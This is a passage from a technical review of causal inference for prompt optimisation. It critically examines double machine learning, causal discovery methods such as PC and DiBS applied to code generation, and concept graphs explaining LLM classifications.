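The effect of an edit can depend on its form. In the records, step-by-step wording was associated with a loss of 4.8 points in mathematics, although this wasn't statistically significant. In a small experiment, Gong and Wen then added a structured step-by-step instruction to 25 questions from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and the share that a small Qwen model answered correctly rose from 28% to 60%. They suggest that optimisers add vague phrases, while their own instruction specified a structure and an answer format. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks in the records was also already 97%, which left almost no room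 for a gain. The experiment doesn't prove that the estimate from the records was confounded, but avoiding step-by-step instructions in mathematics because of that estimate would have been the wrong choice for this model.

### Double machine learning

Propensity weighting models how prompts came to have a feature, while double machine learning also models the score. The analyst predicts both the score and the feature from the confounders, then checks whether the unexplained parts, called residuals, are correlated. In the example log, difficulty alone predicts a score of 91% for easy questions and 48% for hard ones. With long prompts coded as 1 and short ones as 0, it also predicts a length of 0.2 for easy questions and 0.8 for hard ones.

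| | Score | Predicted score | Score residual | Length | Predicted length | Length residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, long | 95 | 91 | +4 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Easy, short | 90 | 91 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hard, long | 50 | 48 | +2 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Hard, short | 40 | 48 | −8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

For each increase of 1 in the length residual, the score residual rises by 5 points on easy questions and 10 on hard questions. These slopes are the conditional effects. A single line fitted to all 200 records has a slope of 7.5, which here equals the average effect.

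The name refers to the two predictions, which the analyst can make with any machine-learning method. The main advantage is that errors in the two predictions affect the result mostly through their product. If each is off by about 0.1, the bias is of the order of 0.01. Models that memorise the records would shrink the residuals towards zero, so analysts usually use cross-fitting, which divides the records into parts and predicts each part with models trained on the others. The method still does not adjust for confounders that the analyst has not recorded.

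### Causal Prompt Optimization

Chen and colleagues use double machine learning in Causal Prompt Optimization, a method that chooses a prompt for each question. The first step turns every question and every prompt into an embedding and compresses it. For MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, this leaves 40 numbers for each question and 15 for each prompt. Call the question's numbers q and the prompt's numbers Z. One model then predicts the score from the question, m(q), and another predicts the prompt's numbers from the question, e(q). Subtracting the predictions gives the residuals:

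score residual = Y − m(q)

prompt residual = Z − e(q)

The last step fits the equation

score residual = θ(q) · (prompt residual) + noise

θ(q) contains one slope for each of the prompt's 15 numbers, and the slopes can vary by question. Chen and colleagues estimate them with a causal forest, a collection of decision trees that group questions whose scores respond to prompts in similar ways. The predicted gain of a new prompt Z over a plain baseline prompt Z₀ is θ(q) · (Z − Z₀).

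The method then uses these predictions to search for a better prompt. A language model writes five variants of the baseline, and the method keeps the three with the largest predicted gains. Two more rounds bring the total to 35 candidates. The method then answers the question using only the candidate with the largest predicted gain, so it doesn't have to test all 35.

Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on unseen questions and prompts, using the rank-agreement measure, where 0 means no agreement. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model to predict the score directly from the question and prompt. They then compared the accuracy of the chosen prompts with that of other methods.

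| | MATH | VisEval (charts) | DABench (data analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement, ordinary model | 0.0441 | 0.0980 | 0.1347 |
| Rank agreement, double machine learning | 0.0608 | 0.1283 | 0.1509 |
| Accuracy, best rival method | 89.33% | 53.25% | 62.33% |
| Accuracy, Causal Prompt Optimization | 90.00% | 54.75% | 65.33% |
| Number of test questions | 300 | 400 | 90 |

The new method came first on all three benchmarks, but by small margins. On MATH it answered 270 questions correctly, and the best rival, APE, answered 268. A paired test would give a p-value of 0.5 if the two methods disagreed on only two questions, and a higher one if they disagreed on more. The lead was six questions out of 400 for charts and about three out of 90 for data analysis. The result tables include no confidence intervals.

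### Was there any confounding to remove?

Chen and colleagues attribute the better predictions to removing confounding by question difficulty, but their data contain no such confounding. In the mathematics records, each question was run with all 201 prompts. The other two sets are also complete, with 102 × 201 = 20,502 records for charts and 164 × 160 = 26,240 for data analysis. Hard questions therefore had the same prompts as easy ones, so the covariance between prompt and difficulty in the bias formula is zero. The best prediction of the prompt from the question is always the average prompt, and subtracting the same average from every prompt removes no confounding. The paper also describes the assignment of prompts as "experimentally controlled".

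The ordinary model was trained on the same complete data, so difficulty could not have biased its estimates of which prompts work. Handling difficulty also gives a method no advantage on the test, because Chen and colleagues calculate rank agreement across the prompts for each question and then average over questions. If a model underestimates how hard a question is, all its predictions for that question are too high by a similar amount and their order stays the same.

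A more likely explanation is that removing the predicted difficulty makes a weak signal easier to find. With the plain baseline prompt, accuracy on MATH ranged from 95% at the easiest level tested to 79% at the hardest. By contrast, nine of the ten prompting methods had overall accuracies between 86% and 90%. An ordinary model trained to minimise prediction error can therefore reduce that error much more by learning which questions are hard than by learning which prompts are good.

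*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of method an S-learner, because a single model receives the treatment along with all the other variables, with no special role for the treatment. If the prompt explains little of the variation in scores, the model may make little use of it, even when the data contain no confounding. Double machine learning first subtracts the predicted difficulty, so the prompt's effect is the main thing left to explain. This can be a real advantage, but the gain is in precision.

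The two models also differ in form. The causal forest assumes that each of the prompt's numbers has a proportional effect on a given question, which may prevent overfitting with only 201 prompts to learn from. Its advantage may also be due to chance. The ordinary model ranked prompts better with 22,000 or 26,000 MATH records, and the causal forest did better only from 29,000 records. Chen and colleagues conclude that a causal method needs enough data to disentangle the confounding. Since there was no confounding, it is more likely that the forest needs more data to estimate its many slopes, or that the scores fluctuate.

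They also suspect that a failure of overlap caused the drop in accuracy on charts, from 54.75% to about 47%, when they kept many more numbers from each embedding. But every question was still paired with every prompt, so overfitting is again the simpler explanation.

Two further tests could settle the matter. First, the researchers could subtract each question's average score over all its prompts, then train the ordinary model on the resulting scores. If it then did as well as double machine learning, the original gain came from precision. Second, they could delete records until hard questions have mostly one kind of prompt and easy questions another, train both models on the remaining records, and check them against the complete data. The deletions would create the confounding that double machine learning is supposed to remove, and the complete data would provide the right answers.

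Chen and colleagues present their method as a way for companies to use logs they already have. But their experiment required tens of thousands of new runs for each benchmark and didn't test the method on a real log. In practice, the choice of prompt may depend on factors that the question's text doesn't show, such as the user's skill. The method would not adjust for these factors because m(q) and e(q) use only the question.

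### Data written by the model itself

In *Eliciting Causal Abilities in Large Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate the records instead of taking them from logs. In their method, Self-Causal Instruction Enhancement, the model writes nine variants of an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". It names eight potentially relevant features, such as directness and clarity, and for each feature it rewrites the original and its nine variants to change that feature. It then scores all 90 instructions on every feature. Running each instruction on five questions gives 450 records. The model executes code to estimate each feature's effect from these records, then writes a new instruction that strengthens the features with positive effects.

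The method tries to satisfy the three conditions by asking the model for features that are independent of one another, precise descriptions of them, and instructions both with and without each feature. But asking for independent features doesn't make them independent, and an instruction rewritten to be more direct will often become shorter and clearer too. Wang and colleagues compared the distributions of the other features between direct and indirect instructions and found them similar enough to use. They also tried to balance the groups by matching instructions with similar propensity scores, but dropped this step because the final instructions did worse, which they attribute to the loss of data. This result is weak evidence about whether the adjustment was needed, because a step can improve the estimates and still lead to a worse final instruction.

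Every instruction was tested on the same five questions, so question difficulty could not confound the comparison. The records can therefore show which of these instructions did better on these questions, but five questions are far too few to estimate an average effect for a whole benchmark, however many instructions the model writes. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the final instructions raised accuracy on nine of ten benchmarks (from 75.5% to 77.3% on GSM8K, for example) and lowered it slightly on the tenth. These results are evidence that the new instructions are useful, but little evidence that the estimated effects are correct, since a capable model might have improved the instruction without those estimates.

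### When the feature and the confounder share a text

Chen and colleagues could treat the question and the prompt as separate texts. In an ordinary log, users write both in one message, which contains both the words that show how hard the question is and the words that make it polite. If an analyst ignores the text, the confounding remains. Adjusting for the whole text eliminates overlap, because the text determines whether the message is polite, so every propensity score is 0 or 1.

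Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a solution, using the example of whether polite emails get faster replies. They keep only the information in the text that helps predict the outcome. For prompts, the analyst would train a language model to predict two scores for each message, one if it is polite and one if it is not. Each prediction has its own output layer, because a single model that received the text and a politeness label could ignore the label. The pair of predictions then replaces the text. The analyst estimates the probability that a message with that pair is polite, then uses this propensity score and the predictions in a form of double machine learning to estimate the average effect for the messages that were polite.

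Suppose the model predicts a score of 80% with politeness and 76% without it, both for a courteous question about tax and for a blunt question about chemistry. The two messages are then treated as comparable, even though they share almost no words. Comparing messages by these predictions discards details that reveal politeness but don't affect the score, which can restore the overlap. In Gui and Veitch's tests, a simpler method that only averaged the difference between the two predictions produced confidence intervals that almost never contained the true effect. Adding the propensity score greatly improved the estimates and the intervals.

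The method still needs politeness to vary among otherwise similar prompts. If every question about tax is polite and every question about chemistry is blunt, and the subject affects the score, it may still be possible to infer politeness from the pair of predictions. The analyst can at least detect this, because propensity scores based on two numbers are easy to estimate and inspect. The method also assumes that the text contains every common cause of politeness and the score. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for such an adjustment.

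## Can a graph from prompt wording to output be learned from data?

An analyst who adjusts for confounders must know or assume which way the arrows in the causal graph point. Causal discovery tries to infer those arrows from data. This appeals to researchers who study prompts because a program can measure hundreds of properties of a text, and nobody knows in advance how those properties influence one another or the output.

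### How independence removes arrows

Suppose an analyst takes a large set of programming prompts and measures how formal the wording is, how long the sentences are, and how well a model's code scores. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.6 between formality and sentence length, −0.5 between sentence length and the score, and −0.3 between formality and the score. Because −0.3 equals 0.6 × (−0.5), formality and the score are unrelated among prompts with equally long sentences, which is called conditional independence given sentence length.

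The PC algorithm, a classic method described in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), uses such facts to rule out arrows. It starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It then tests whether each pair is independent, first on its own, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. If a pair is independent in any of these tests, the algorithm removes its line. In the example, all three pairs are correlated, so the first round removes nothing. The second round removes the line between formality and the score, which leaves formality — length — score, without arrowheads.

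*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that three graphs fit data from a chain like this equally well, however much data there is, if the relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed. For each graph, the table gives the implied effects, in standard deviations, of raising the cause by one standard deviation.

| Graph | Effect of formality on score | Effect of length on formality | Effect of length on score |
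|---|---|---|---|
| formality → length → score | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| formality ← length → score | 0 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| formality ← length ← score | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

The analyst can rule out the last graph, because the model writes the code after reading the prompt. But this order doesn't show whether formal writing leads to longer sentences or long sentences lead writers to choose formal words. The analyst therefore can't say whether less formal wording would improve the code.

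Researchers could determine which way the arrow runs between formality and sentence length, the middle variable, by setting sentence length at random. If formality doesn't change, the arrow must run from formality to length.

The data do reveal the direction of the arrows when two variables are independent overall but become related once the analyst fixes a third. Both arrows must then point to the third variable, which is called a collider. For example, suppose formal wording and a large number of requirements each make sentences longer but are unrelated to each other. Among prompts with equally long sentences, the more formal ones will tend to have fewer requirements. The PC algorithm looks for colliders first and then works out which other directions follow from them.

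### Which assumptions choose among the graphs?

Removing lines already requires assumptions, including faithfulness, which rules out independence that arises only because effects cancel. Suppose each unit of detail in a prompt raises the score by 2 points directly but also makes sentences one unit longer, and each unit of sentence length lowers the score by 2 points. Detail then directly affects the score but is uncorrelated with it. The PC algorithm would remove the line between them and wrongly conclude that sentence length is a collider, meaning that both detail and the score influence it.

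In general, such a cancellation occurs when β + αγ = 0, where β is the direct effect and αγ is the product of the effects along the indirect path. Exact cancellation may be rare, but Ni notes that near-cancellation is also a problem when data are limited, because a test can miss a weak association. According to *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models* (2012), nobody can test faithfulness in its general form from the data, and if faithfulness fails, the inferred graph may be far from the true one.

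The PC algorithm also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. A related algorithm, FCI, drops this assumption but may leave more directions undetermined.

Further assumptions can distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. One method, LiNGAM, assumes linear relationships and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, a cause might be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and its effect might be the cause plus noise that is also −1 or +1. The effect is then −2, 0 or 2. Predicting the effect from the cause leaves an error of −1 or +1, whatever the cause was. In the opposite direction, the best straight line predicts the cause as half the effect, so the error is 0 when the effect is −2 or 2, but −1 or +1 when the effect is 0. The size of the error depends on the predictor only in the wrong direction, so the method can identify the true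 one. With bell-shaped noise, this asymmetry disappears.

Other methods assume that every variable has the same amount of noise. A variable without causes then has the smallest variance, because its effects add their own noise to the variation they get from it. The result therefore depends on units. Measuring sentence length in characters instead of words would increase its variance and could reverse an arrow, even if the prompts stayed the same. Curved relationships can also reveal a direction if the noise is added to the curve. Ni points out that leaving out a mediator can break this additive-noise assumption even if it holds for every direct link. This matters for prompts because no list of features describes a text completely.

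### A graph for code generation

Ji and colleagues applied causal discovery to prompts in their 2023 study of code generation. They used APPS, a set of 10,000 Python problems with tests and reference solutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote problems using the twelve options described earlier: six instructions, three roles (such as a student) and three scenarios (such as a programming competition). GPT-Neo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 then wrote three solutions to each of about 6,000 prompts. All three models are long out of date, so the findings about them are mainly of historical interest.

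For each prompt, the researchers recorded the twelve flags, the 255 linguistic features and ten measures of the code. Five concern correctness: the share of tests passed, runtime errors, syntax errors and two scores for similarity to the reference solution. The others cover similarity among the three solutions, timeouts, style violations and possible security problems.

Checking every possible graph would be hopeless. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* gives the number of graphs without cycles as 29,281 for five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Ji and colleagues used DiBS, an algorithm that Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name. DiBS gives each variable two lists of numbers, one for its role as a cause and one for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from variable i to variable j is

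P(i → j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α uᵢ · vⱼ))

where uᵢ is the first variable's list as a cause, vⱼ is the second variable's list as an effect, and α controls how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. The algorithm adjusts the lists in small steps so that the resulting graphs fit the data, with a penalty for cycles. As it raises α, the probabilities harden into definite arrows. It normally runs many copies of this search at once and returns a collection of graphs, so that users can see how often each arrow appears. Ji and colleagues report a single graph for each model, without these frequencies.

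They learned each graph in two parts, then joined them. They applied DiBS first to the flags and the linguistic features, then to the linguistic features and the code measures. This order is well founded because GPT-3.5-Turbo received the instruction before it wrote the text, and the coding model received only the text. The order fixes the direction of every arrow between groups, but not of the arrows between linguistic features, which have the same ambiguity as the arrow between formality and sentence length.

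| Model | Nodes | Arrows | Arrows per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 45 | 192 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50 | 177 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 180 | 4.0 |

Lorch and colleagues tested DiBS on simulated graphs with an average of two arrows per node, about half as dense as Ji and colleagues' graphs. They also tested it on measurements of 11 proteins whose network of influences was already known to biologists. The best version of DiBS ranked a true arrow above a false one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The version that came closest to the known network drew about 13 arrows per graph but was still 23 changes away from it. Ji and colleagues had far more data per variable than the simulations did. They had about as many measurements as the protein study, but more than four times as many variables.

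The choice of version also affects what the arrows mean. One version in Lorch and colleagues' paper gives the same score to all graphs that imply the same independences, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Ji and colleagues don't state which version they used.

### From arrows to explanations

With the graph in hand, Ji and colleagues used double machine learning to estimate the average effect of each rewriting option on each code measure. They kept the three measures that each option affected most. They then looked for the linguistic features that carry each effect. For every feature L with a path of arrows leading to a code measure C, they calculated its average value with the option, l₁, and without it, l₀. The feature's share of the explanation is

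E[C | do(L = l₁)] − E[C | do(L = l₀)]

and the features with the largest values become the explanation. These values needn't add up to the option's total effect. If formality affects the score only by making sentences longer, both features receive credit for the same influence.

The options affected the three models differently. Asking for a shorter text had its largest effect on syntax errors in GPT-Neo, on similarity to the reference solution in GPT-3.5-Turbo and on the pass rate in GPT-4. In the two newer models, long and formal rewrites generally made the code less similar to the reference, while short and fluent ones made it more similar. Ji and colleagues suggest that longer versions add unnecessary or misleading information and that formal wording complicates the logic. They advise users to remove redundant information and avoid formal language.

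Their pilot experiment doesn't support this advice for the pass rate, which rose slightly with longer rewrites, fell slightly with shorter ones and rose by 0.6 points with formal ones. These differences may be due to chance, but a gain in similarity is still weak evidence of a gain in correctness, because code can solve a problem without resembling the reference solution.

Roles and scenarios did better, with positive effects in 13 of 18 cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 15 of 18 for GPT-4, but they worked poorly for GPT-Neo.

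The features that supposedly carry these effects are harder to interpret. In GPT-Neo's graph, the main explanation in 12 cases was a measure of variety in determiners (words such as "the" and "each"), the number of different determiners divided by the square root of the total number of determiners. Ji and colleagues take this odd result as a sign that GPT-Neo had overfitted to its training data. Another possibility is that the measure partly reflects the length of the text. English has few determiners, so in a long text the total keeps growing after the number of different ones has levelled off, and the measure falls. In the newer models' graphs, the most frequent explanations were vocabulary variety and features of named entities such as people and places. These sound more sensible, but vocabulary variety also tends to fall as a text gets longer.

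### Which claims need the learned graph?

The researchers chose the rewriting options themselves. As long as they did so without regard to the problem, the total effect of an option is the difference between the average results with and without it. This estimate doesn't depend on a learned graph, so errors in the graph cannot invalidate it. The same is true of an option's effect on a linguistic feature, l₁ − l₀.

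The graph matters for the remaining link, from the feature to the code. Nobody set the linguistic features directly, so this link rests on observational data. Ji and colleagues assume that their 255 features capture every interaction between the prompt and the other variables. The option can affect the code only through the text, because the coding model receives nothing else, but the measured features may not capture all of that effect.

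A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. Without an instruction, prompts average 18 words per sentence, and 60% of the programs pass. When told to write a longer version, the rewriter adds a false detail to 30% of the problems and leaves the rest unchanged. The false detail lowers the pass rate to 40% and raises the average sentence length to 24 words, but sentence length itself has no effect on the code.

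| | Share of longer rewrites | Words per sentence | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false detail | 70% | 18 | 60% |
| False detail | 30% | 24 | 40% |
| All longer rewrites | 100% | 19.8 | 54% |

The instruction lowers the pass rate by 6 points, from 60% to 54%, but none of the linguistic features measures whether a detail is false. Each extra word per sentence is associated with a drop of 20/6 (about 3.3) points, and the instruction adds 1.8 words per sentence on average. The product is exactly 6 points, so sentence length appears to explain the entire effect. But shortening the sentences without removing the false details would not raise the pass rate.

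Problem difficulty is another possible confounder. APPS labels every problem with a difficulty level, but Ji and colleagues' 277 variables don't include it. If hard problems tend to have longer descriptions and more varied vocabulary, DiBS may draw arrows from those features to the pass rate even if changing the wording would make no difference. Lorch and colleagues themselves warn that it is often impossible to test whether unmeasured confounders are absent.

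Dropping features that are uncorrelated with the output can also create a hidden confounder. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, screening for correlation with the score would drop the detail feature. If detail accounts for half the variation in sentence length, a regression without it would estimate that each unit of sentence length lowers the score by 1 point, when the true effect is 2 points.

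### Does good prediction show that the arrows are right?

Ji and colleagues had no true graph to compare with the learned ones, so they tested whether the learned graphs could predict the code measures from the rewriting options and the original problem's linguistic features. They report R², the share of the variation in those measures that the predictions account for.

| Measure | GPT-Neo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
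|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Syntax errors | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity to reference (BLEU) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Timeouts | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Security problems | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The score for security was perfect because the scanner found no security problems in any of GPT-Neo's code, so always predicting zero was correct. The scanner found only 13 problems in GPT-3.5-Turbo's code and four in GPT-4's, too few to predict well. Ji and colleagues recognised that this measure was uninformative and left it out of the later analysis.

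The other values are high, but a graph can predict well even if its arrows point the wrong way. In the example of formality and sentence length, the best prediction of the score is −0.5 times the sentence length, whichever way the arrow between the two features points. R² is 0.25 in both cases, although formality affects the score in only one of the graphs. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that a graph is correct, which is what Ji and colleagues need. Their reasoning, that a correct graph would predict accurately, is plausible but doesn't establish this.

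High values may also mainly reflect differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose pass rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 40 points. An option that raises the rate by one point, as longer rewrites did in the pilot, would account for less than 0.02% of the variation if half the prompts received it. Unless the options have large effects that cancel out across problems, most of the predictive success for the pass rate must come from the original problem's features. The graph could therefore predict pass rates well even if it were wrong about every rewriting option. The paper also doesn't mention testing the predictions on problems that DiBS hadn't used.

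### Choosing prompts with the graph

Ji and colleagues ran a more practical test of the graph by using it to search for better prompts. They represented each combination of instructions as a string of ones and zeros, so that 100000 means "make it short" and 110000 means "make it short and fluent". A genetic algorithm repeatedly kept the most promising strings, recombined them and changed some digits at random. They used the learned graph to estimate how each combination would affect the code, so they didn't have to generate code for every candidate. The table shows similarity to the reference solution, measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared sequences of words.

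| | GPT-Neo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.707 | 0.501 | 0.487 |
| Change with best single instruction | −0.137 | +0.024 | +0.045 |
| Change with combination chosen using the graph | −0.097 | +0.053 | +0.075 |

The chosen combinations beat the best single instruction for all three models, but GPT-Neo did even better with the original prompt. Ji and colleagues again attribute the GPT-Neo result to overfitting. In one of their examples, GPT-Neo produced the same code whether the problem asked it to count lowercase or uppercase letters.

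The gains for the newer models suggest that the estimates were useful for choosing combinations of instructions. They provide little evidence about the arrows from linguistic features to code, because the search could have used the instructions' total effects, which can be estimated without a graph. Comparing it with a search based only on total effects would show whether the graph contributed anything. The table also doesn't show whether more programs passed their tests.

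### Later studies set the features directly

Later work on code generation has mostly avoided learning the graph. In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) specify the structural causal model themselves. They intervene separately on the natural-language instructions, the code and the input-output examples in a prompt, and include the meanings of the text and the code as unobserved mediators. An earlier version of *CodeSCM* reports that input-output examples, in addition to the instructions, significantly influence the models. *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* also uses causal inference to compare possible influences on poor coding style, and finds that prompt wording and model design are especially important.

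In *CAM*, Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026) study systems in which several language-model agents plan and write a program together. Each agent passes its output to the next, so the researchers could draw the graph's arrows from the workflow instead of learning them from data. They divided the intermediate outputs into 12 features, such as the requirement analysis and the list of required packages. For problems the system had solved, they had a language model insert a realistic error into one or more features, then ran the rest of the process to see whether the final program failed.

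The resulting rankings of features agreed closely with human annotators' rankings, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.91. Without ties, 88% to 96% of feature pairs would be in the same order. The annotators' judgements aren't known to be correct either, but each ranking is based on interventions on the features. However, the study measures how much damage errors do and doesn't show how a change of style would affect a correct specification.

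Researchers can also change linguistic features directly. *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite each prompt in 26 ways, each meant to make one kind of linguistic change, such as to vocabulary or sentence structure. The effects differed between tasks. A rewrite may still change several features at once, but researchers don't have to infer from correlations whether vocabulary affects the output.

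Discovery is still attractive for variables that an experimenter cannot set directly. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use it to learn a graph of the concepts a model perceives in a text. They have no true graph for comparison either, so they judge the learned graph by its predictive fit and stability.

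## Can a causal graph show how a model combines concepts?

Suppose a language model reads a patient's description and diagnoses migraine. Comparing its outputs with and without the words about light sensitivity can show that deleting them changes the diagnosis, but not whether it also changes how the model interprets the headache. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues try to capture such intermediate steps in a graph, with arrows from the text to the concepts the model identifies in it, between those concepts, and from the concepts to the prediction. They argue that doctors and developers could use these graphs to choose between models by checking whether they find each model's reasoning acceptable.

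### Building the graph in four stages

In the first stage, the model classifies every text, and its predictions replace the correct answers in the data. The graph is meant to explain what the model predicts, including its mistakes.

The same model then receives small batches of texts with these predictions and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. For every text, it also assigns each concept one of the eight values described earlier. The researchers drop concepts that rarely distinguish the classes. In the diagnosis task, they keep a concept only if more than a third of the texts have a value that favours one or two of the three diagnoses. The final list has at most five concepts.

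In the third stage, the model produces more texts by rewriting the existing ones many times to create rarer combinations of concept values. Five concepts with eight values each allow 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations, but the diagnosis task has only 1,448 descriptions. Symptoms also tend to occur together, because one illness causes several of them. If light sensitivity almost always appears with a migraine-like headache, the original texts can't show how the model would interpret one without the other.

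Finally, an algorithm called σ-CG learns the arrows from the labelled texts. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) introduced it for systems that may contain cycles, in which two variables influence each other. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues chose it because a model's interpretations of the headache and the light sensitivity might affect each other.

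Like the PC algorithm, σ-CG relies on tests of independence. In Forré and Mooij's experiments, each test result has a weight of ln(p/α), where p is the p-value and α is a chosen threshold. If α is 0.01, a p-value of 0.5 gives +3.9, which is evidence of independence, and a p-value of 0.0001 gives −4.6, which is evidence of a link. The algorithm then searches for the graph that contradicts the least evidence, measured by the sum of the absolute values of the contradicted weights. Several graphs may tie.

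### Following one text through a chain

One of the paper's examples starts with "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light". The program selects the concept of light sensitivity and picks a diagnosis at random, in this case migraine. The model already treats light sensitivity as evidence of migraine, so the program prompts it to weaken that link while keeping the other concepts fixed. The model might write "I feel a strong headache since this morning".

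The model labels the new text, and the program accepts the edit if it meets two conditions. First, the chosen concept must have moved in the requested direction, so the value for light sensitivity must no longer include migraine. Second, no more than one or two other concepts may have changed, depending on the setting. Suppose headache is another concept, and its value changes from "migraine only" to "all three diagnoses" because nothing in the text now suggests migraine. The edit still passes because this is only one side effect. The researchers allow a few side effects because they expect real dependencies between concepts to cause some.

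If an edit fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. The program adds each accepted text to the data and uses it as the starting point for the next edit, which might add a fever. The program goes through all the concepts 11 times, so with five concepts it can produce up to 55 new texts from one description.

The procedure is modeled on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a large set of possibilities by proposing small random moves and accepting or rejecting each one. In those methods, the acceptance rule ensures that the samples follow a known target distribution. The edit chains have no such target, so how often a combination appears among the edited texts partly reflects which edits the model tends to write.

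### Do the arrows predict the model's answers?

The researchers studied Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B on three tasks. The models diagnosed migraine, sinusitis or influenza, classified 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and judged which of two answers to a Reddit question was better. The Reddit questions were too varied for a single graph, so each got its own, with 48 graphs for Gemini, 18 for Qwen and 10 for GPT-OSS. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in over 30% of cases, so the models judged every pair in both orders.

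The researchers had no true graph for comparison, so they tested how well each node's parents (the concepts with arrows pointing to it) predict its value. They reason that if a graph is right, the other concepts add no information about the model's answer once its parents are known. They fitted a logistic regression to predict the answer from its parents, and compared its accuracy with that of regressions on other sets of concepts.

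| Task | Model | Accuracy, graph parents | Average accuracy, other sets | Parents among the top three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Gemini | 67% | 61% | 100% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-OSS | 67% | 59% | 100% |
| Diagnosis | Qwen | 63% | 56% | 50% |
| Film reviews | Gemini | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Film reviews | GPT-OSS | 84% | 78% | 100% |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Judging answers | Gemini | 79% | 74% | 57.5% |
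| Judging answers | GPT-OSS | 83% | 78% | 53% |
| Judging answers | Qwen | 64% | 62% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time for diagnosis and 50% for the other tasks, and a randomly chosen set of concepts would be in the top three about 12% of the time. The parents beat the average in every row. When the researchers predicted the concepts themselves, the parents still beat the average by between 1 and 11 percentage points. The parents ranked lowest for Qwen on diagnosis, where at least three other sets did as well or better in half the rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the appendix that other sets sometimes tied with the parents but never outperformed them.

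The comparison also favours the parents because the researchers excluded every rival set that contains all of them. If three of the five concepts are parents, 15 of the 27 rival sets contain only one or two concepts. Three concepts will usually predict better than one or two, whether or not the arrows are right. If all five concepts were parents, every rival set would be smaller, so a graph with too many arrows could do very well.

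The excluded sets would provide a better test. If the parents contain everything relevant, adding a fourth concept to them shouldn't improve the prediction. If it does, an arrow may be missing. This comparison wouldn't require generating any new texts.

Accurate prediction is an even weaker test of arrows between concepts, such as those in Ji and colleagues' graphs, because it doesn't show which way an arrow points.

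### Are the graphs stable?

The researchers checked whether the chains had run long enough by measuring how much each batch of edited texts changed the overall distribution of concept combinations. This change shrinks automatically as the data grow, so they compared it with two reference curves, one for batches with only new combinations and one for batches that repeat existing ones. The measured change started near the first curve and moved towards the second.

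For diagnosis and film reviews, they also learned ten graphs at each successive stage, each from a random 80% sample of the data, and kept the arrows that appeared in at least five. The main text states that the graphs eventually stopped changing, but according to the appendix, this was true only for Gemini and Qwen, while the differences for GPT-OSS settled at a low level above zero. Stability shows that more data of the same kind would hardly change the graph, but if the editing procedure creates a misleading association, more edits will only make the wrong arrow more stable.

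In another test, regressions fitted to both the original and edited texts predicted better on average than regressions fitted to the originals alone. However, the researchers had expanded the test set with the same procedure, which favors training data that contain edited texts.

For diagnosis, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and Qwen and GPT-OSS added fatigue. These match symptoms the dataset's designers built into the descriptions, which is good evidence that the second stage can find relevant concepts. However, the arrows between the concepts differed from model to model. For film reviews, the three models had only enjoyment in common. Gemini's list also included sincerity and focus, while Qwen's included audience appeal and emotional impact.

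Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues suggest that the models rely on different reasoning mechanisms. But they ran the concept search only once for each model and acknowledge that batching the texts differently could produce different concepts. Repeating the search with the same model would show how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

### Other reasons for two readings to be related

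The text is a common cause of the headache and light-sensitivity readings, and a phrase such as "a headache that gets worse in the light" directly affects both. The usual remedy is to hold the common cause fixed, but that doesn't work here because the readings hardly vary when the text is fixed.

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) allowed for common causes when they learned graphs for image classifiers. In one simulation, they trained a network on images in which the correct response depended only on vertical bars and circles. Circles also made rectangles more likely. They left circles off the list of features, and their algorithm correctly attributed the link between rectangles and the network's output to a missing common cause. They note that an analyst may know in advance that the features of an image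 can't cause one another. If the same were true of a model's concept readings, every arrow between concepts in Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' graphs would be wrong.

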